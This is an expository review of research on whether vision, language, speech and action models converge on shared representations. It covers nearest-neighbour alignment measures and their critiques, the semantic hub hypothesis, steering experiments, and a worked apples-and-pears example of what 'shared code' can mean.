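Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one representation of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of an apple and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same apple, so networks that model either kind of data well should end up representing the same facts.

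Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge on a shared representation. Each task a network has to solve rules out some ways of representing the data, so a network that solves many tasks has fewer options left. Larger networks can learn a wider range of representations, which makes them more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

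To measure agreement, they give captions to a language model and the matching pictures to a vision model. They then find each item's nearest neighbours within each model and average the share that the two models have in common. Wang and colleagues later applied this measure to Qwen3. Like other forms of representational similarity analysis, it never compares a text vector directly with an image vector.

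Language models that predicted text better had neighbours that more closely matched those of the vision models. Language models that agreed more with the image model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were more alike than the weaker ones.

Other researchers had already connected separate models directly. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues trained a single linear map from a vision model's vectors to a language model's input. The language model could then caption pictures and answer questions about them, although its weights had not changed. Moschella and colleagues also got a decoder trained on French to work with an encoder trained on English.

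Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is limited when two channels carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an apple's shape but not its colour.

### How large is the agreement?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test was too easy because it used only 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. In a set that small, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car might be some other vehicle for both models, because the set contains nothing closer.

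They kept the same pictures and captions as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the scores were:

| Size of collection | Ten nearest neighbours | Single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Even in the small collection, the vision and language models shared an average of only 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours. In a large one, the vision model may match an image of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the caption to one about the same make. Agreement between two models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew, so the drop in agreement between vision and language models isn't just a result of having more items to choose from.

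A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, because ten random picks from 15 million items would almost never match. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between text and images persisted as the collection grew. The models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

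Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions did not produce detailed agreement, which suggests that missing caption details, such as a car's pose, don't fully explain the mismatch. They also found that agreement improves with better language models but levels off among recent ones. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports instead that the improvement continues if the captions are clean and informative enough, although agreement between text and image models remained well below agreement between models of the same kind.

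Some of the measured agreement could also be accidental. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, which would be above a typical score even if the models had nothing in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling the captions among the pictures 500 times and finding the best match each time. The paper concludes that the structure of relations converges more than the exact geometry does.

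*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also calibrates the measures. According to Koepke and colleagues, the evidence for agreement in overall similarities then largely disappeared, but agreement in nearest neighbours survived. They suspect the surviving agreement is coarse too, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already about 1% of the collection.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes from these corrections that a match partly due to chance correlations can't establish that two models represent the same thing, and that researchers need to look at what each model uses its representations for.

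In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data, so they don't expect larger models to overcome it. This is compatible with Merullo's result, because a map can be good enough for captioning without fully aligning the two kinds of representation.

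### What do the models agree about?

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, looked for the layers and the content responsible for the agreement. If the rows of X are a vision model's vectors for a set of pictures, and the rows of Y are a language model's vectors for their captions, they choose the weights W that minimise

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term discourages large weights. The score is the average correlation between predicted and actual values on new items. Researchers can also predict in the other direction, from captions to pictures, and the two scores can differ.

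On 1,000 captioned photographs, the scores were low in the earliest layers of both the language and vision models and highest in the middle to late layers. Early language layers could predict late vision layers, but early vision layers predicted every language layer poorly. This makes sense because a caption names the objects, whereas a vision model has to identify them from pixels.

Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees had no notable effect. Removing the background lowered the scores, and removing the foreground objects lowered them further. The agreement therefore depends more on what a picture shows than on its colours or orientation.

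Scrambling the words in the captions greatly lowered the scores for predicting language vectors from pictures, but not the scores for predicting image vectors from captions. He et al. take the drop as a sign that word order matters in mapping from vision to language. A simpler explanation is that scrambling gives the language vectors peculiarities that no picture could predict, so the score would fall even if the two models shared no information about word order. The lack of a drop in the other direction suggests that the two models agree mainly about which things are present, and much less about who does what to whom.

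Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same picture raised the scores, with little further gain after about ten captions. Averaging those of several pictures for the same caption also helped. Neither helped when the researchers paired captions with the wrong pictures. Matching captions and pictures thus seem to share a common core, with each adding its own details, which fits the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues describe.

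He and colleagues see evidence of finer agreement. When people chose between two computer-generated pictures for the same prompt, the pictures they preferred matched the prompt's language vectors better. But people may have preferred the pictures that showed everything in the prompt, and a model could detect a missing object with only a coarse code.

### An agent trained to act

Milano and Nolfi extended the comparison to a network that learned language only by following instructions. Their simulated agent moved around a small grid containing coloured balls, boxes and keys, and learned to imitate 10,000 demonstrations of tasks such as "pick up the blue key". The word vectors initially carried no information about meaning, so everything the network learned about the words came from the actions they called for.

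The researchers compared the agent's vectors for the instructions with those of other models, using precision@15, a score based on the 15 nearest candidates. The agent scored 0.70–0.73 against Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and BLIP (a model trained on images and text), close to the language models' scores against one another. Its agreement with CLIP (another image-text model) and BERT was much weaker. Guessing would score about 0.14 if all the instructions were candidates.

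Milano and Nolfi take this as evidence that language, vision and action converge on partly shared meanings. But the test used only 108 instructions, one for every combination of six verb phrases, three objects and six colours. Any network that represents these three parts separately will place "pick up the blue key" near "pick up the red key". Some of the agreement could come from this regular design.

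The comparison also used only vectors for written instructions, not for movements. It therefore shows that learning through action can organise words much as reading does, but not that an action and a sentence produce the same code. A more informative test would use similarly worded instructions that require different movements, such as pushing a ball and pushing a door.

### Apples and pears in one model

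Within a single model, researchers can compare vectors from different channels directly, but the result depends on how they do it. Suppose a model has these vectors:

| | Word | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, −2) |
| Pear | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, −2) |

The first two numbers identify the fruit and the third identifies the channel. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. All four vectors have a length of √5, so

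apple word and pear word: (0 + 0 + 4) / 5 = 0.8

apple word and apple image: (1 + 0 − 4) / 5 = −0.6

By this measure, the word "apple" is much closer to the word "pear" than to a picture of an apple. The vectors group by meaning instead if we subtract from each one the average for its channel, which is (0.5, 0.5, 2) for words and (0.5, 0.5, −2) for images. The word and the image for apple both become (0.5, −0.5, 0), so their cosine is 1. The word for pear becomes (−0.5, 0.5, 0), so its cosine with the word for apple is −1.

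A consistent offset between the vectors for images and those for text is called a modality gap. It shows that the model encodes which channel an input came from, but not that the rest of the code differs between channels. Subtracting each channel's average removes the gap only because the offset is the same for every fruit. If apples and pears had different offsets, some of the difference would remain.

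### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that language models bring different kinds of input into a common space in their middle layers. The idea comes from a theory of the brain in which a hub in the anterior temporal lobe connects the sensory areas. (In a related finding, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, report that language models better predict activity in brain areas that respond consistently to a concept in sentences, word clouds and pictures.)

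The hypothesis makes two predictions. The first is that a Chinese sentence should be closer to its English translation than to an unrelated English sentence. This test is lenient. The model with apples and pears would pass it despite its large gap, because the word "apple" has a cosine of −0.6 with the picture of an apple and −0.8 with the picture of a pear.

The second prediction is that a model trained mostly on English should have middle-layer vectors close to those for English words, whatever the input. Wu and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly to a vector from an earlier layer, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped there.

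In four models, sentences and their translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. While Llama-3 processed Chinese text from Wikipedia, the logit lens favoured the English translation of the next word from about layer 17 until layer 31, near the end. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern was reversed. BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, showed no dominant language in its middle layers, but translations still had similar vectors, so a shared code doesn't need to be based on one language.

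The vector for "5+3" was close to that for "five plus three", as we would expect if numerals and number words already have similar embeddings. More informatively, it was also closer to the vector for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value.

After a comma in a Python list, the logit lens gave "and" a higher probability in the middle layers than the token that actually came next. It also showed the name of a function's argument, such as "end", before the specific number the program required.

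Wu and colleagues compared models' representations of sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with their representations of formal descriptions of who did what. The sentences were closer to the matching description than to one with the two names swapped, so the common space contains some information about roles. BLOOM, however, did little better than chance on this test.

In LLaVA and Chameleon, which take in images and text, the representations of photographs were closer to those of their own captions than to those of other captions. SALMONN, which takes in sound and text, showed the same pattern for recordings and their labels. When LLaVA processed plain squares of colour, the nearest word was the name of the colour for just over 20% of image patches at best, which is far more than chance given the size of the vocabulary.

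LLaVA's result is also less surprising because the model receives its images through CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Some of the agreement between images and text may already be present in CLIP's output before the language model processes it.

### Steering one kind of input with another

To test whether the hub influences what the model does or is only a by-product of training, Wu and colleagues used English words to change how the models processed other kinds of input. Adding the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad" made Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts more positive, about as effectively as using the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words.

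In the arithmetic experiment, Llama completed expressions such as "4=1+3" while the researchers pushed the vector at the plus sign from "three" towards "two". At the strongest setting, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" or the equivalent in over 90% of cases. Because the model also added the missing 1, the change must have affected the calculation as well as the number it named. In Python, pushing from "end" towards "start" turned calls such as range(5) into range(0, 5) in up to 67% of cases.

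The researchers replaced Chameleon's vectors for a patch of one colour in an image with a vector made from the names of colours, then asked the model which colours the image contained. Each image had two colours, and they altered only one to check that the new word did not appear in every answer. They also used English animal names to change whether SALMONN identified a sound as coming from a mammal. They report that such interventions reliably had the intended effect.

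These results show that later layers can use a vector made from words in place of one made from a picture or a sound, but not that pictures and sounds normally produce that vector. A stricter test would take the difference between the model's vectors for a red patch and a blue one, add it while the model processes text about a red apple, and check whether the model then treats the apple as blue.

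### Features that respond to text and pictures

Some of the features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same subject in different languages and in both text and images. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature, on average, when the model read the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese or Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge. Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport also responded to relevant pictures.

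The researchers trained the autoencoder only on text, so it could not have learned to group pictures with words. Any response to a picture must come from something the model's own vectors for text and images have in common. But the researchers chose these features as clear examples, and they don't report what share of the millions of others respond to pictures. The model could have a common direction for a famous bridge and still have many features that respond only to text or only to images.

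### Speech and text in different units

A model can also keep speech and text separate at the level of individual units. In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) looked for units that indicate which language a model is receiving. They had two models translate speech and text from German, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese into English. For each language, separately for speech and text, they selected the 1,000 units that best distinguished it from the other four.

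| Model | Units shared between speech and text | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 5–7% | 14–15% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 45–47% | 14–16% |

In SeamlessM4T, the units that track the language of speech and those that track the language of text overlapped less than random selections from the same parts of the network, so the model appears to use largely different units for each. In Qwen2-Audio, the overlap was about three times what chance would produce, and every shared unit marked the same language in speech and text.

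These units indicate whether the input is French or Japanese, not what it means. SeamlessM4T could use separate units to identify the language and still have one code for "apple" in speech and print. SeamlessM4T also has separate encoders for speech and text that feed a common decoder, while Qwen2-Audio does most of its processing in one decoder. With only one model of each type, we can't tell whether this design difference explains the difference in results.

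Another group of units in SeamlessM4T affects which language the model writes. Nakai and colleagues identified these units while the model was transcribing speech, then fixed their values while it was repeating written text. This changed the output language, with an effect 36% as large as for speech when the units were identified at the sixth step of generating the output, and 49% as large at the eleventh. The same model can therefore represent the input language separately for speech and text, but control the output language partly through units that both share.

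Some developers build a similar progression from separate to shared processing into their models. *Gestalt* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate feed-forward units for images and text in its first four layers and shared units in later layers. Separate codes in the early layers of such a model would reflect its design more than the effects of training.

### When a picture and a sound lead to different answers

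If a model represented equivalent pictures and sounds in the same way, it should give the same answers to questions about them. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, tested this on three omni models, which take in text, images and sound. They asked multiple-choice questions with four options, giving the evidence once as a picture and once as a recording. The benchmark labels the two groups of questions "external" and "spatial". The models gave different answers to this share of them:

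| Model | External (1,350 questions) | Spatial (465 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23% | 65% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 61% | 54% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36% | 70% |

Two independent random guesses would differ 75% of the time, so some of these models were close to guessing on the spatial questions. A high rate of disagreement might mean only that a model is bad at locating things from sound, not that it uses separate codes for sounds and images.

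Cho and Park then examined the vectors at the position where the models give their answers. A probe could classify the evidence as a picture or a recording with perfect accuracy, so the vectors still encoded the channel at this late stage. But this information did not explain the disagreements, because subtracting the average difference between the channels hardly changed how well another probe could predict which questions would get two different answers.

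Pictures and recordings shared a code for the model's answer. A single linear probe trained on both recovered the model's choice of A, B, C or D in at least 93% of cases. The three dimensions the probe used were almost at right angles to the direction that distinguished pictures from recordings, so the answer was encoded largely independently of the type of input.

When the researchers pushed the vector strongly towards another answer in both channels, the two answers still agreed on 75–95% of the questions where they had agreed before, so the push had much the same effect in each channel. When they pushed it in only one channel, the answers differed in 77–100% of cases. Pushing along the directions that best predicted disagreement changed answers no more than pushing along random directions did.

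The common code for answers is weaker evidence for a semantic hub than it might seem. The model has to produce the same letter "B" whether the input is a picture or a recording, so the task forces its representations of the two to become similar by the final layer. To show that pictures and recordings share a code for their content, researchers would need to find a similar match in earlier layers, before the model has selected a letter.

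### What "shared" has to specify

A claim that two channels share a code could be about the geometry of the vectors, the units that carry them, or how later layers use them. The model with apples and pears shows how two channels can share a code in one of these senses but not another.

| What the channels might share | Result for apples and pears |
|---|---|
| Similarities within each channel | Shared: apple and pear have a cosine of 0.8 both as words and as images |
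| Whole vectors | Not shared: the word and the image for apple have a cosine of −0.6 |
| The direction from pear to apple | Shared: (1, −1, 0) in both channels |
| Units | Partly shared: the first unit is active for apples in both, but the third depends on the channel |
| Effect on later layers | Unknown until we specify those layers |

Even if we look only at geometry, the answer depends on whether we compare similarities, whole vectors or directions. Most research on convergence between separate models covers only similarities.

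Rotating the space can change how individual units respond without changing the geometry. A 45-degree rotation that mixes the first and third numbers turns the word for apple into (−0.71, 0, 2.12) and the image into (2.12, 0, −0.71). The first unit is now positive only for images and the third only for words. Every cosine is unchanged, but a researcher who looked at these two units would conclude that the channels are separate.

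Common directions don't guarantee common use either. In the original code, suppose a unit in the next layer computes

ReLU(first number + third number − 2)

For the word "apple" this is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. For the image of an apple it is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, which the ReLU sets to 0. The unit also outputs 0 for both the word "pear" and the image of a pear. It therefore responds only to the word "apple", even though a probe trained to distinguish the two words would also distinguish the images perfectly.
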